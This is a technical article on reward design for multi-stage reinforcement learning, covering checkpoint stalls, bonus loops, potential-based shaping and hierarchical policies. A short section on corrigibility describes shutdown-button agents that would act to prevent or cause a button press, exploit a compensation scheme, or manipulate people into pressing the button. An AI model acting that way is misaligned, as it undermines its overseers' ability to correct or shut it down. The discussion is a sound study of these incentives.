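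The ten steps to B then earn 10, so the total without discounting is 0.5. With a discount factor of 0.99, those ten steps are worth 9.47 at the time of crossing, so the total is −0.03 and hovering, which earns 0, is slightly better. With a discount factor of 0.95, the total is −1.9. A single wrong subtraction can therefore make the agent stall under a reward that should not cause stalling.

OmniGibson's *potential_reward*, part of the documentation for a robot simulator, shows how the error could arise. The program computes a potential, such as the distance to the goal, when an episode begins, then bases the reward on how the potential changes at each time step. This works well with one fixed goal. If a designer's distance function switched targets during the episode, the program would also have to recompute the stored potential for the new target at the switch.

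Another solution is to measure progress along a single route. ROAR's *Reward Function*, a documentation page for a racing project, treats all the waypoints as points on one circular path. At each step, the program finds the point on the path closest to the vehicle, and the reward is the increase in that point's distance along the path since the last step. Passing a waypoint does not change what the program measures, but a similar error can still occur at the finish line, where the distance returns to zero, unless the program accounts for the new lap.

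### Delaying the final success

If passing the last checkpoint ends the episode, the agent gives up all further rewards, as if it had entered a stage in which every reward is 0. The stall condition then applies with V equal to whatever the agent receives for success.

With the positive reward and an extra 1 per step for the finished stage, the robot can earn more by waiting near B than by finishing. If the episode ends successfully when the robot comes within half a unit of B, it can stay just outside that range and earn about 1.8 per step. At a discount factor of 0.99, waiting there indefinitely is worth about 180, which is more than a success reward of 100. In an episode with a fixed time limit, the robot would do best to wait until the last possible step and then finish, earning both the waiting rewards and the reward for success.

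The reward in this example ranks the states correctly, since it is highest for finishing, lower for being near B and lowest for being near A. The error appears only when the designer adds up the rewards over time. Knox reports that 83 per cent of the experts in the user study designed rewards by ranking states by desirability, and that they reasoned poorly about how rewards accumulate.

*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) analyses the same problem in adversarial imitation learning, where an agent learns to copy an expert. A classifier called the discriminator estimates the probability D that a step came from the expert. A common reward is −log(1 − D), which is never negative, so the agent has a reason to keep the episode going, whatever the task.

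Their example has three states. The expert goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal, which ends the episode. The agent can also step back from state 2 to state 1, for which it earns about 0 because the expert never does this. Let x be the reward for going from state 1 to state 2 and y the reward for the final step:

- direct route: x + γy
- one detour: x + γ²x + γ³y

The direct route earns more reward than the detour only if x is less than y(1 − γ²)/γ. With a discount factor of 0.99, x must be less than about 2 per cent of y. Kostrikov and colleagues calculate values of about 0.3 for x and 0.477 for y, so an agent earns more reward by taking the detour, even though it imitates the expert less well.

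Their remedy is to learn a reward for the state after the episode ends and count it as if the agent received it forever. A designer who writes the reward by hand can do something similar by letting the episode continue after success. The robot on the track would then earn 2 per step at B, which is worth 200, more than the 180 from waiting. If the episode has to end, a single reward of 200 on success would have the same effect.

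Negative rewards have the opposite bias. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) found that agents with positive rewards left tasks unfinished, while agents with negative rewards tended to end episodes early. In the simpler environments, agents with negative rewards learned to complete the task even when D was fixed at 0.5 and carried no information about the expert. They completed it only because finishing stopped the penalties, so their success does not show that the reward described the task well.

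*DERAIL* (2020) turns this into a test for learning algorithms. An agent can alternate between two states until time runs out, or move to a third state and end the episode. Every reward is +1 in one version and −1 in the other. An algorithm biased towards ending episodes does well on the negative version and badly on the positive one, and the opposite bias reverses these results.

A designer cannot always fix a delay by subtracting a constant from every reward. Knox points out that adding or subtracting a constant is guaranteed to leave the best policies unchanged only if all possible trajectories from a given state have the same length. Subtracting 2 per step in the example would change the reward for waiting from 1.8 to −0.2. This would give the robot a reason to finish, but also a reason to end the episode in any other way it could, including by crashing.

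The size of the constant matters in practice too. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) tests per-step bonuses of 0, 1 and 5 for keeping a simulated walker upright. A bonus of 1 gave the best results. Without a bonus, the agent struggled to discover how to walk, and when the bonus was too large, it exploited the bonus and neglected the rest of the reward.

### Compensation for a change of reward

The same inequality appears in work on agents that can influence whether someone changes their reward. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) considers an agent with a shutdown button. The agent scores outcomes with one utility function if nobody presses the button, and with another, which favours shutting down, if somebody does. It will give up some utility to prevent the press if shutdown gives it too little, or to cause the press if shutdown gives it too much. The paper examines a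 compensation that makes the two cases equal in expected utility, but finds that it creates other bad incentives. Suppose that a coin toss is worth 10 for heads and 0 for tails. An agent that only watches expects 5. If it builds an arm that presses the button on tails, it expects 10, because the compensation is based on what happens when the button isn't pressed, and the button now goes unpressed only on heads.

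Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, define a similar correction for an agent that moves from one reward function to another. At the change, the agent receives the value it could have obtained under the old reward minus the value it expects under the new one. At A on the track, the old reward would be 0 for ever and the second stage is worth −53.4 at a discount factor of 0.99, so the compensation is 53.4. The robot no longer stalls, because it can drive to A as if no switch would follow. But it has no reason to trigger the switch itself. If the checkpoint also required the robot to close its gripper, standing at A with the gripper open would earn just as much. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) notes that exact indifference often leaves an agent's choice undefined. A staged task therefore needs compensation above the point of indifference,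 so that the agent prefers to go on. The designer wants the agent to bring about the switch at a checkpoint, but with a shutdown button, such a preference could lead the agent to manipulate people into pressing it. Goldstein (2024), in *Shutdown seeking AI*, considers this danger less serious than Soares and colleagues do.

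## Theory: why stage bonuses cause loops and how potential-based shaping removes them

A bonus for passing a checkpoint can outweigh the drop in reward that follows, but an agent that can earn the bonus more than once may never finish the task.

### A loop in numbers

Suppose that a robot earns 1 every time it enters the checkpoint zone and 10 when it reaches the final target, 20 steps further on, where the episode ends. It earns nothing else, and the discount factor is 0.99. If the robot enters the zone once and drives on to the target, its return from the moment of entry is:

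1 + 0.99²⁰ · 10 ≈ 9.2

If it backs out and re-enters every two steps for ever, its return is:

1 + 0.99² + 0.99⁴ + … = 1 / (1 − 0.99²) ≈ 50.3

Looping is worth more than five times as much as finishing. To make finishing worth more, the designer would have to raise the final reward from 10 to more than 60 or cut the bonus to less than 0.17. The table shows how these figures depend on the discount factor.

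| Discount factor | Entering once and finishing | Re-entering for ever | Bonus above which looping is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.2 | 5.3 | 0.29 |
| 0.99 | 9.2 | 50.3 | 0.17 |
| 0.999 | 10.8 | 500.3 | 0.02 |

In the stall example, a higher discount factor made passing the checkpoint more attractive. Here it favours the loop, because the agent can collect the bonus repeatedly but the final reward only once. A designer who raises the discount factor to fix a stall may therefore create a loop.

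The program can break the loop by recording that the robot has crossed and giving the bonus only once, as a reward machine can. Potential-based shaping instead subtracts the bonus when the robot leaves.

### Potential-based shaping

The method comes from Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. The designer gives every state a number Φ, called its potential, and adds an extra reward to each step:

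extra reward = γΦ(new state) − Φ(old state)

Ng and colleagues proved that a policy is best with this extra reward if and only if it is best without it. This holds for any potential the designer chooses, so a bad choice cannot change which policy is best.

For the loop above, let the potential be 1 inside the checkpoint zone and 0 outside, and let this extra reward replace the bonus. Entering the zone now earns 0.99 · 1 − 0 = 0.99, and leaving it earns 0.99 · 0 − 1 = −1. The robot leaves one step after entering, so discounting reduces the −1 to −0.99, and the two rewards cancel. If the robot waits inside, it loses 0.01 per step, and the discounted total is still 0 when it leaves. The loop is therefore worth less than driving to the target, which is worth 8.2.

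The γ in the formula makes the cancellation exact. If the program paid 1 for entering and −1 for leaving, the robot would gain 0.01 per round, or about 0.5 over an endless loop. That is too little to outweigh a final reward of 10, but it could matter if the final reward were small or far away.

*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a set of slides on the theorem, illustrates it with a row of four positions leading to a goal. Each move gives a reward of −1, and reaching the goal gives +100. If the designer adds 3 for every move to the right, a step right gives +2 and a step left gives −1, so the agent gains 1 each time it goes right and back. If the bonus is instead the change in a potential that is 0, 3, 6 and 9 along the row, a step left gives −4, and the round trip gives −2, the same as without the bonus.

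Klassen also quotes Randløv and Alstrøm's account of their bicycle experiment, which confirms that the loop came from a reward for approaching the goal, not from one for balancing. The agent circled its starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

A program can also convert an existing extra reward into a potential-based one. *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) does this for intrinsic motivation rewards, such as bonuses for exploring. In two small test environments, one with a locked door and one with a cliff, the method kept the agent from settling on a worse policy and could speed up training.

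### Why the extra rewards cancel

Suppose that an agent passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. Its discounted extra rewards add up to:

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) + …

The term γΦ(s₁) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and so does γ²Φ(s₂). Every potential between the first and the last cancels in this way, so after n steps the sum is:

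γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

If the run never ends, γⁿ shrinks towards 0, and so does the first term as long as the potentials are bounded, leaving only −Φ(s₀). The agent cannot influence its starting state, so the extra reward changes every policy's return by the same amount and does not affect how the policies rank.

The same holds for single actions. Let Q(s, a) be the return an agent expects after taking action a in state s and then following a given policy. Shaping changes this to Q(s, a) − Φ(s), which subtracts the same number from the value of every action in that state. As Klassen notes, this is true for any policy, so a nearly optimal policy remains nearly optimal.

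Ng and colleagues also showed that the potential form is necessary when the designer knows nothing more about the task, because any other extra reward for moving between states may make a worse policy look best. Without discounting, any extra reward that adds up to zero around every closed loop is a difference of potentials. An extra reward that doesn't have this form must therefore produce a gain or a loss around some loop, which changes the best policy in some tasks.

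Reward changes that are not potential-based may still be harmless in a particular task. For example, a one-off stage bonus cannot affect the choice of route if every route to the goal passes through the same checkpoint and the agent has no reason to delay or to end the episode early. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) describes all the reward changes that preserve the best policies of a given task.

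### Potentials from distances and subgoals

The theorem does not identify which potential helps an agent learn. Klassen points out that the ideal one is the value of each state under the best policy. With this potential, the best action has an expected shaped reward of 0 and every worse action has a negative one, so the agent can choose correctly by looking one step ahead. A designer who knew these values would not need to train an agent, but one who doesn't can try to approximate them.

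Ng and colleagues did this on a square grid with the start and the goal in opposite corners. The agent loses 1 per step, without discounting. Its moves go in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and in a random direction otherwise, so each attempt to approach the goal gains roughly 0.8 squares. A reasonable estimate of the value of a state is therefore:

Φ = −(number of squares to the goal) / 0.8

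They tested this potential and one half its size against learning without shaping.

In a second test, the agent had to collect four numbered flags in order before going to the goal. The state recorded how many flags it had collected. With n for that number and t for the estimated number of steps needed to go straight to the goal, the potential was:

Φ = −t · (5 − n − 0.5) / 5

This potential divides the route through the four flags to the goal into five legs of equal length and places the agent halfway along the current one. If t is 50, the potential is −45 at the start, −35 after the first flag and −5 after the fourth. Without discounting, the agent earns an extra 10 for each flag and cannot earn it again because n never falls. The potential does not depend on where the agent is between two flags, so Ng and colleagues also tried a more finely tuned estimate.

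Agents with these potentials learned faster than those without shaping. Both tests used small grids and reasonable estimates, so they do not show how much a less accurate potential would help.

### Shaping at a target switch

In the worked example of the previous section, the robot waits half a unit short of A, and B lies 10 units beyond A. Suppose that its only task reward is 10 for reaching B, which ends the episode, and that the designer adds a potential to guide it there. There are two obvious choices:

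- **Current-target potential:** minus the distance to the current target
- **Whole-route potential:** minus the distance still to travel, through A if necessary, to B

The table gives the extra rewards at a discount factor of 0.99. When the robot crosses to A, the current-target potential falls from −0.5 to −10, so the extra reward is 0.99 · (−10) + 0.5 = −9.4. The whole-route potential rises from −10.5 to −10, so the extra reward is 0.99 · (−10) + 10.5 = +0.6.

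| Event | Current-target potential | Whole-route potential |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting one step outside the checkpoint | +0.005 | +0.105 |
| Crossing to A | −9.4 | +0.6 |
| First step from A towards B | +1.09 | +1.09 |
| Last step to B | +1 | +1 |
| Total for waiting for ever | 0.5 | 10.5 |
| Total for crossing and driving to B | 0.5 | 10.5 |

With either potential, the total extra reward is the same whether the robot waits forever or drives to B, so the reward of 10 at B makes driving there better. The penalty of 9.4 does not cause a true stall, because the robot recovers it in full on the way to B.

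The progress rewards discussed earlier correspond to these potentials without discounting. Measuring progress towards A up to and including the crossing, and towards B afterwards, gives the whole-route potential. The subtraction error corresponds to the current-target potential, and it made waiting slightly better than passing. Putting γ in the right place makes the penalty slightly smaller and the rewards for later steps slightly larger, which removes the advantage of waiting.

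### Why a harmless potential can still delay learning

A potential that leaves the best policy unchanged can still make it harder to find. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, explains how. Many algorithms keep a table of Q-values, estimates of Q(s, a) that they update after every step. Wiewiora compared an agent that receives potential-based shaping with an unshaped agent whose Q-values start higher by Φ(s). Given the same experiences, both make the same updates. They also behave alike if they choose actions by the differences between Q-values, as almost all common methods do.

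Shaping with a fixed potential is therefore equivalent to giving the agent a first guess about the value of each state. The current-target potential corresponds to guesses of −0.5 just outside the checkpoint and −10 just beyond it. If the agent tries each action once and completely replaces its old estimates, its new estimates are 0.99 · (−0.5) ≈ −0.5 for waiting and 0.99 · (−10) = −9.9 for crossing. It now prefers to wait and crosses again only when it happens to try a random action.

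With the whole-route potential, the estimate for crossing is also −9.9, but the estimate for waiting is 0.99 · (−10.5) ≈ −10.4, so the agent prefers to cross. The two potentials differ only up to and including the checkpoint. Beyond it, both rise steadily towards B, so an agent that crosses by chance gets equally good guidance from either.

Wiewiora notes that in tasks where the agent must reach a goal, initial Q-values below the true ones can make the time needed to find the goal grow exponentially with the number of states and actions. If the initial values are too high, the time grows only polynomially, at least when actions have predictable results, because whatever the agent tries turns out worse than its initial estimate and the agent moves on to something else.

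Wiewiora's proof covers tables of Q-values. A neural network changes its estimates for many states at once, so the equivalence is only a rough guide to what happens in PPO and similar methods. Wiewiora suggests that a potential may still be useful when states are continuous, as they are for most robots, because it can express knowledge that the agent's representation of the state cannot.

### A small reward for standing still

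When the robot stands still, its potential does not change, but the formula still multiplies the new potential by γ. The extra reward is −(1 − γ)Φ, which is positive wherever the potential is negative. A robot 200 units from its goal, with a potential of −200 and a discount factor of 0.99, receives:

- 2.99 for a step towards the goal
- 2.00 for standing still
- 1.01 for a step away from the goal

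The three kinds of behaviour are ranked correctly, and over an endless run each earns the same total extra reward. However, an agent that has just started learning gets a positive reward for every action it tries. If its value estimates start at 0, the first action it tries looks better than the others, so it may keep repeating that action.

Adding a constant to the potential changes this. If the designer adds 300 everywhere except at the end of the episode, the potential at 200 units is 100, and standing still gives a reward of -1 per step. A constant reward or penalty per step is also a form of potential-based shaping, with the same potential in every state. Knox's warning that such constants can make an agent delay success or seek a crash does not apply when the last state of an episode has a potential of 0, because the final step then cancels what the constant has added or taken away.

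### The end of an episode

The cancellation leaves the term γⁿΦ(sₙ), which vanishes only if the run goes on forever, whereas real training episodes end. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) shows that this term can change the best policy because the agent's actions influence where the episode ends.

In his example, the agent chooses between two goals, each of which ends the episode. The left goal earns 0 and has a potential of 1,000, the right goal earns 100 and has a potential of 10, and the state before them has a potential of 0. With shaping, the left goal earns 1,000γ and the right goal earns 100 + 10γ. The agent therefore prefers the worthless left goal whenever the discount factor γ is above about 0.1.

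Grześ's solution is to set the potential to 0 in the state where an episode ends, even if it ends because time ran out. The same state keeps its usual potential when the agent only passes through it. Setting the last extra reward to 0 instead, as he proposed in earlier work, is not enough, because the same problem would occur if the states just before the two goals had different potentials.

On the track, the leftover term can bring back the incentive to stall. Suppose an episode ends after 100 steps and the designer uses the current-target potential without Grześ's correction. A robot that waits outside the checkpoint collects a total extra reward of 0.3, while an unskilled robot that crosses and then stays at A until the episode ends collects −3.2. Neither reaches B, so both get 0 from the task itself, and the extra reward favors the robot that waited. With the correction, each collects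 an extra reward of 0.5.

The correction can produce odd-looking rewards on the last step. With the whole-route potential, when a robot crashes half a unit short of A, its potential jumps from −10.5 to 0 and it receives 10.5 at once. The best policy doesn't change, because the robot would have collected the same amount by waiting forever, but an inexperienced agent may learn to crash before it learns anything else. A potential closer to the true values reduces this risk. With a final reward of 10, the designer could use 10 minus the remaining distance. Crashing one unit short of B then gives a reward of −9, while reaching B from the same place gives 10 − 9 = 1.

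### Potentials that change during training

A designer may want to improve the potential while the agent learns, or let a program estimate it from data. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, prove that this is safe if the program uses each potential as it stood when the agent visited the state:

extra reward = γΦ(new state, time of arrival) − Φ(old state, time of arrival there)

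The terms then cancel as before, unless the program recalculates the old state's potential with the new function before subtracting it.

Devlin and Kudenko tested the result with deliberately bad potentials in a maze whose shortest route takes 41 steps. The agent lost 1 per step and earned 100 at the goal. One group of agents received a new random potential between 0 and 50 every time they entered a square. Another group received random potentials that tended to be higher further from the goal. After 1,000 episodes, in an experiment repeated 100 times, both groups had learned the 41-step route, though more slowly than agents without shaping. A potential can therefore mislead an agent throughout training without changing what it finally learns, at least in a maze small enough for a table of Q-values.

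Wiewiora's equivalence does not hold when the potential changes during learning, because the agent's initial value estimates cannot contain information that becomes available later. Devlin and Kudenko regard this as an advantage, since a changing potential can keep steering the agent's exploration.

### A potential that penalises lack of progress

Gu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *STO-RL*, use a potential that depends on time to remove the reward for standing still. A language model divides the task into K stages and writes a function that assigns a stage number k, from 1 to K, to every state. With t for the current step and T for the maximum length of an episode, the potential is:

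Φ = −(t / T) · (1 / k)

The potential falls as time passes and rises when the agent reaches a later stage. Suppose T is 100, the discount factor is 0.99, and the agent is in stage 1 at step 50, with a potential of −0.5. If it is still in stage 1 at the next step, its potential is −0.51 and the extra reward is 0.99 · (−0.51) + 0.5 ≈ −0.005. If it has moved to stage 2, its potential is −0.255 and the extra reward is about +0.25.

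Gu and colleagues prove that a step without progress always receives a negative extra reward if:

γ > (T − 1) / T

At step t, an agent that stays in the same stage loses potential because t grows to t + 1, but it also gains because the formula multiplies the new potential by the discount factor γ. The loss is larger if γ exceeds t / (t + 1), which is highest on the last step. With γ at 0.97, the agent in the example would gain about 0.005 by standing still. For the loss to be larger on every step of a 1,000-step episode, γ must be above 0.999, which is higher than most deep reinforcement learning uses.

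The extra reward for reaching stage 2 grows during the episode, to about 0.45 on step 90, but the agent gains nothing by delaying because the penalties it collects in the meantime cancel the increase.

In Gu and colleagues' formula, the potential is not 0 at the end of an episode, so the leftover term remains. An agent that reaches the goal after n steps receives an extra −γⁿ · n/(T · K), which is small when n is small and K is large. In their tasks, this favours quick success, as the task reward does. It would be more harmful if the agent could crash, because an early crash would be penalised less than a long failed attempt. With T at 100 and a discount factor of 0.99, crashing in stage 1 after five steps adds about −0.05, while staying in stage 1 until time runs out adds about −0.37.

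Gu and colleagues tested the method in offline reinforcement learning, where the agent learns from a fixed set of recorded episodes. In two simple grid worlds, all methods reached the goal every time by routes of the same length, but theirs needed the fewest training iterations. In two mazes with continuous movement, it succeeded in 68 and 55 per cent of 100 trials, compared with 24 and 17 per cent for the same learning algorithm without the extra reward. In the larger maze, an agent that imitated the recorded actions did about as well, at 58 per cent, but took longer routes on average.

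These comparisons show that the stage information helped, but not that the dependence on time did, because Gu and colleagues did not compare their potential with one that uses only the stage number. The stages did not have to be perfect. Some of the four language models they tried included dead ends in their stages for the larger maze, and the agents still achieved competitive success rates.

### One-off and repeatable stage bonuses

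Many designers give plain stage bonuses without using potentials. *Computational Benefits of Intermediate Rewards for Goal-Reaching Policy Learning* (Zhai, Baek and colleagues, 2021) examines when this works, focusing on one-way checkpoints, which the agent can visit at most once per episode. In Pac-Man, for instance, a food pellet disappears when the player eats it.

The theory measures learning by rounds of value iteration, a method that updates the value of every state from the values of its neighbours. Information about a reward travels back one step per round. With a reward only at the goal, the agent needs as many rounds to learn which way to go as there are steps from start to goal. With a bonus at each one-way checkpoint, it needs only as many rounds as there are steps in the longest stretch between consecutive rewards. In one small grid, the bonuses reduce the number of rounds from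 eight to three. Evenly spaced checkpoints therefore help most, and a bonus just after the start hardly helps.

Experiments with Q-learning show the same advantage. In a maze with a single path, agents that also earned a one-off bonus of 1 at marked squares reached the goal in all 100 trials after 36 training episodes, compared with 10 trials for agents that earned only the final reward. In a maze with locked doors, bonuses of 2 for picking up a key or opening a door raised successes after 40 episodes from 3 to 90. Zhai and colleagues found the same pattern with three deep learning algorithms, including PPO.

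The bonuses can also make the agent choose a longer route. In another maze, the shortest successful route took 12 steps and a longer one took 24 but passed more doors and keys. With a final reward of 10 and a discount factor of 0.9, agents settled on the longer route, where they collected bonuses totaling 12. Taking the shorter route raises the discounted final reward by only about 2.3, which is less than the extra bonuses add. When Zhai and colleagues raised the final reward to 1,000, this advantage grew to about 225, and the agents learned to take a route of about 12 steps. Each bonus could be collected only once, which prevents loops but still allows detours. If all routes pass the same checkpoints in the same order, the agent finds the shortest path with or without bonuses.

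A Pac-Man test compared one-off and repeatable rewards. The agent earned 10 for winning and −10 for being caught by the ghost. The table shows how often it won after 1,000 and 2,500 training episodes.

| Reward per pellet | Reward per step survived | Wins after 1,000 episodes | Wins after 2,500 episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6% | 96.0% |
| 1 | 0 | 78.0% | 98.4% |
| 10 | 0 | 93.6% | 97.9% |
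| 1 | 1 | 2.5% | 12.9% |

The pellet rewards mainly saved time, since the agent without them caught up in the end. The survival reward, which the agent could earn at every step, kept it from winning most games. The agent concentrated on dodging the ghost, neglected the food and eventually got caught.

Zhai and colleagues also construct a case in which no amount of computation helps the agent reach the goal. A checkpoint gives a reward of 100 every time the agent enters it, the goal gives 10, and the discount factor is 0.9. The agent can re-enter the checkpoint at every step by walking into a wall, for a discounted total of 100 / (1 − 0.9) = 1,000, so it never leaves. Even if the goal were one step away, leaving would be better only if the checkpoint reward were less than 1.

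They recommend keeping repeatable rewards small compared with the final one, and they point to OpenAI's reward function for the computer game Dota 2. It gave 5 for winning and between 2.25 and 4.5 for destroying a tower, which can happen only once per tower. It gave 0.006 per unit of gold, which players gain throughout the game. The safe size for a repeatable reward depends on the discount factor and on how often the agent can collect the reward. In the example at the start of this section, a bonus of 0.1 is safe at a discount factor of 0.99 but causes a loop at 0.999.

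## Theory and tests of splitting the task among separate policies

A designer can also deal with the drop in reward at a checkpoint by training a separate policy for each stage. On the track, one policy learns to reach A, another learns to drive from A to B, and a program or a higher-level policy decides which of them controls the robot. This is a form of hierarchical reinforcement learning. The first policy never experiences the second stage, so it doesn't learn to avoid that stage, but it also doesn't learn to leave the robot in a good position to begin it.

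### Options and MAXQ

Sutton, Precup and Singh introduced options, one of the standard frameworks, in 1999. An option consists of a set of states in which it can start, a policy, and a probability of ending for each state the agent reaches. On the track, an option for reaching A could start anywhere short of the checkpoint and would end with probability 1 on passing it. A higher-level policy selects an option, and that option's policy controls the robot's movements until the option ends.

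In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition*, Dietterich (2000) defines each subtask by what it has to achieve. The designer specifies when the subtask ends, which actions or smaller subtasks it may use, and a pseudo-reward for each state in which it can end. The pseudo-reward is typically 0 for the intended endings and negative for all others.

*Hierarchical Linearly-Solvable Markov Decision Problems* (2016) explains that pseudo-rewards affect only the policy learned for the subtask. They do not enter the subtask's value function, which higher levels use to choose between subtasks. A higher level therefore gains nothing from a subtask's pseudo-reward by calling it repeatedly, whereas an agent might repeat a stage to collect a repeatable bonus.

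Dietterich's example is a taxi on a small grid that must fetch a passenger and deliver them to a destination. Each action costs 1, and a successful delivery earns 20. The top level values the choice of a subtask as follows:

value of choosing a subtask = reward during the subtask + reward for the rest of the task

Suppose the taxi is three squares from the passenger, whose destination is five squares further on. Fetching the passenger takes three moves and a pickup, for a reward of −4. Delivery takes five moves and a drop-off, for −6 + 20 = 14, so the total is 10. The top level uses both numbers, but the policy that fetches the passenger learns only from the −4.

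### When a separate first policy still stalls

In the earlier worked example, with a discount factor of 0.99, a single policy for both stages stalls because waiting is worth −50 and crossing is worth −53.4. If the first stage has its own policy, whose training episodes end at the checkpoint, crossing is worth 0 regardless of the distance to B, so the policy crosses.

With the positive reward 1/(1 + d²), the same split would make the agent stall. The agent earns 0.8 per step by waiting, which adds up to 80, while crossing ends the episode and so stops all further reward. The designer would have to add a reward of more than 80 for finishing the stage. Splitting the task makes every checkpoint the final success for one of the policies, so the incentive to delay success can arise at each checkpoint.

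A separate policy can also stall if its reward does not match its checkpoint. Erskine and Lehnert (2022), in *Developing cooperative policies for multi-stage reinforcement learning tasks*, trained a simulated robot arm to grasp a peg and insert it in a hole. The first-stage reward depended on how close the gripper's fingers were to the peg, but the arm had to grasp the peg to reach the second stage. When each stage had a separate agent, the first agent hovered near the peg. Although it had no second-stage loss to avoid, it had little to gain from grasping.

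### Two doors and two kinds of optimality

Suppose that a robot must leave a room and reach a target in the next one, losing 1 per step. The room has two doors:

| Door | Steps to the door | Steps from the door to the target | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 4 | 12 | 16 |
| South | 6 | 5 | 11 |

A first-stage policy whose episode ends at either door learns to take the north door. The second policy then drives to the target by the shortest route, which takes 12 steps. Each policy is optimal for its own stage, but the robot takes five more steps than necessary.

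Dietterich calls such a solution recursively optimal, meaning that each subtask's policy is the best one given the policies of the subtasks it uses. A hierarchically optimal solution has the highest return possible with the given division into subtasks. In this example, it uses the south door. Dietterich proved that his learning algorithm, MAXQ-Q, converges to a recursively optimal policy, which may not be hierarchically optimal.

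The two can differ only if a stage can end in more than one state. According to Dietterich, earlier researchers had not noticed the problem because each of their subtasks had a single end state. The taxi's pickup stage, for instance, always ends on the same square with the passenger on board, so the quickest pickup is also best for the whole trip. But a robot can reach a checkpoint such as "within half a metre of A" in many states, with different speeds, headings and postures.

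A pseudo-reward can correct the choice of door. With an extra penalty of 7 for finishing at the north door, the first policy's return is −11 there and −6 at the south door. Any penalty above 2 would be enough, but the designer has to know roughly how much harder the second stage is from each door.

Another solution is to give the first policy the full value of the second stage, −12 or −5, as a reward when the first stage ends. This also leads the robot to the south door, but it can make the agent stall again. On the track, a first policy that received −53.4 on crossing would again score higher by waiting. Penalizing each ending relative to the best one avoids this problem, because the best ending then carries no penalty.

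### Training each stage with the next stage's critic

Erskine and Lehnert's method lets the learning algorithm estimate how each ending affects the next stage. Every stage has its own policy and its own critic. While the first critic estimates the rewards of its own stage, the first policy learns to maximise a mixture of two critics:

η · (own critic) + (1 − η) · (next stage's critic)

The cooperative ratio η lies between 0 and 1. The critics can have very different ranges, so the program rescales each one to run from 0 to 1 within every training batch.

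This rescaling removes information about how much the choice matters in each stage. If a batch contained only the two doors, the north door would score 1 on the first critic and 0 on the second, and the south door the reverse. The policy would choose the south door whenever η was below 0.5. Suppose the second stage takes 6 steps from the north door and 5 from the south door. The north door is then better overall, with a total of 10 steps against 11, but the rescaled scores are the same, so the policy still chooses the north door only if η is above 0.5.

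Erskine and Lehnert derive the ratio that restores the original balance, which is the first critic's range divided by the sum of both ranges. This gives 2/9 in the first case and 2/3 in the second. In practice, they tried nine ratios on each task.

The main test was a maze with two, three or four rooms in a row. Each room had two exits, one of which led to a dead end. The reward within a room rose from 0 at the left to 1 at the right, so it did not indicate which exit was correct. The table gives success rates for the maze and the peg task, with the best cooperative ratio for each.

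| Method | 2 rooms | 3 rooms | 4 rooms | Peg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate agents using the next critic | 100% | 62% | 79% | 40% |
| Separate agents | 54% | 20% | 14% | 13% |
| One agent for the whole task | 100% | 0% | 0% | 11% |
| Separate agents with transition policies | 43% | 50% | 40% | not tested |

In the two-room maze, the ordinary separate agents soon reached a high success rate and then got worse. As they refined their routes, they more often took the shorter path, which led to the dead end. More training thus improved each agent's performance on its own stage but lowered the success rate on the whole task. The single agent eventually solved this maze but took more than three times as long.

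When a stage ends badly, a transition policy tries to move the agent to a better starting point for the next stage. This didn't work in the maze because the wrong path ended too far from the correct door. In the peg task, the single agent's problem was instead its grip. It hurried to the hole by dragging the peg by the narrow section, and an arm that holds the peg there cannot insert it fully.

The comparison favours the new method somewhat, since its figures come from the best of nine ratios and each method had only five training runs, or three for the transition policies. A poor ratio could give worse results than no cooperation. At 0.5, success in the two-room maze fell to 5 per cent, which Erskine and Lehnert attribute to the policy being pulled towards both of two exits.

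In a further test with three rooms, giving the first two policies different ratios raised success to 78 per cent, from 54 per cent with a shared ratio. The best setting was 0.1 for the first policy and 1 for the second, so the second policy did not take the third room into account. The method also accounts for only one stage ahead. If an action matters for a later stage but not for the next one, the next critic's values may not reflect it.

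### Moving on before a subgoal is reached

Dividing the task into stages can itself rule out the best route. If the room in the example had a third exit that led straight to the target, a policy that had to use one of the two doors could not take that exit.

In *Accelerating reinforcement learning on a robot by using subgoals*, Van Vliet, Caarls and colleagues studied this problem with MAXQ on Leo, the small humanoid whose leg had to step onto a platform. The reward was −3.75 per time step and 100 for completing the task. Each subtask also received a pseudo-reward of 100 for reaching its subgoal and −100 for leaving its allowed operating region.

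In 100 simulated runs, two subgoals halved the time the leg needed to learn a reasonable movement. After 50 minutes of training, however, the leg took more steps to reach the platform than one trained without subgoals. The subgoals were probably not on the best path, and those furthest from it gave the worst final performance.

The team then used hierarchical greedy execution, which Dietterich had also described. The program interrupts a subtask and lets the top level choose again, so the leg can head for the next subgoal before reaching the current one. The subtask's own policy would continue to the subgoal to collect its pseudo-reward of 100, but the top level compares subtasks only by their effect on the real task.

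Van Vliet and colleagues introduced the interruptions gradually, because a subtask that never finishes cannot learn to reach its subgoal, and the top level updates its estimate of a subtask only when that subtask ends. The chance of an interruption per time step started below 2 per cent, reached 50 per cent after 295 seconds and was 100 per cent from 300 seconds onward. The leg learned to cut corners. It still learned faster than the leg without subgoals, and its final performance came close to that leg's.

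### Hand-offs between household skills

A hand-off is the state the agent is in when one policy stops and the next takes over. In 2021, Szot and colleagues introduced the Home Assistant Benchmark, in which a simulated robot tidies a house, puts away groceries or sets a table, using skills such as navigating, picking up an object and opening a drawer. They found that sequences of separately trained skills often failed on these tasks. The hand-off could be a state that was absent from the next skill's training or that the skill could not handle. For example, the robot could drive to a spot where its arm could not reach the object.

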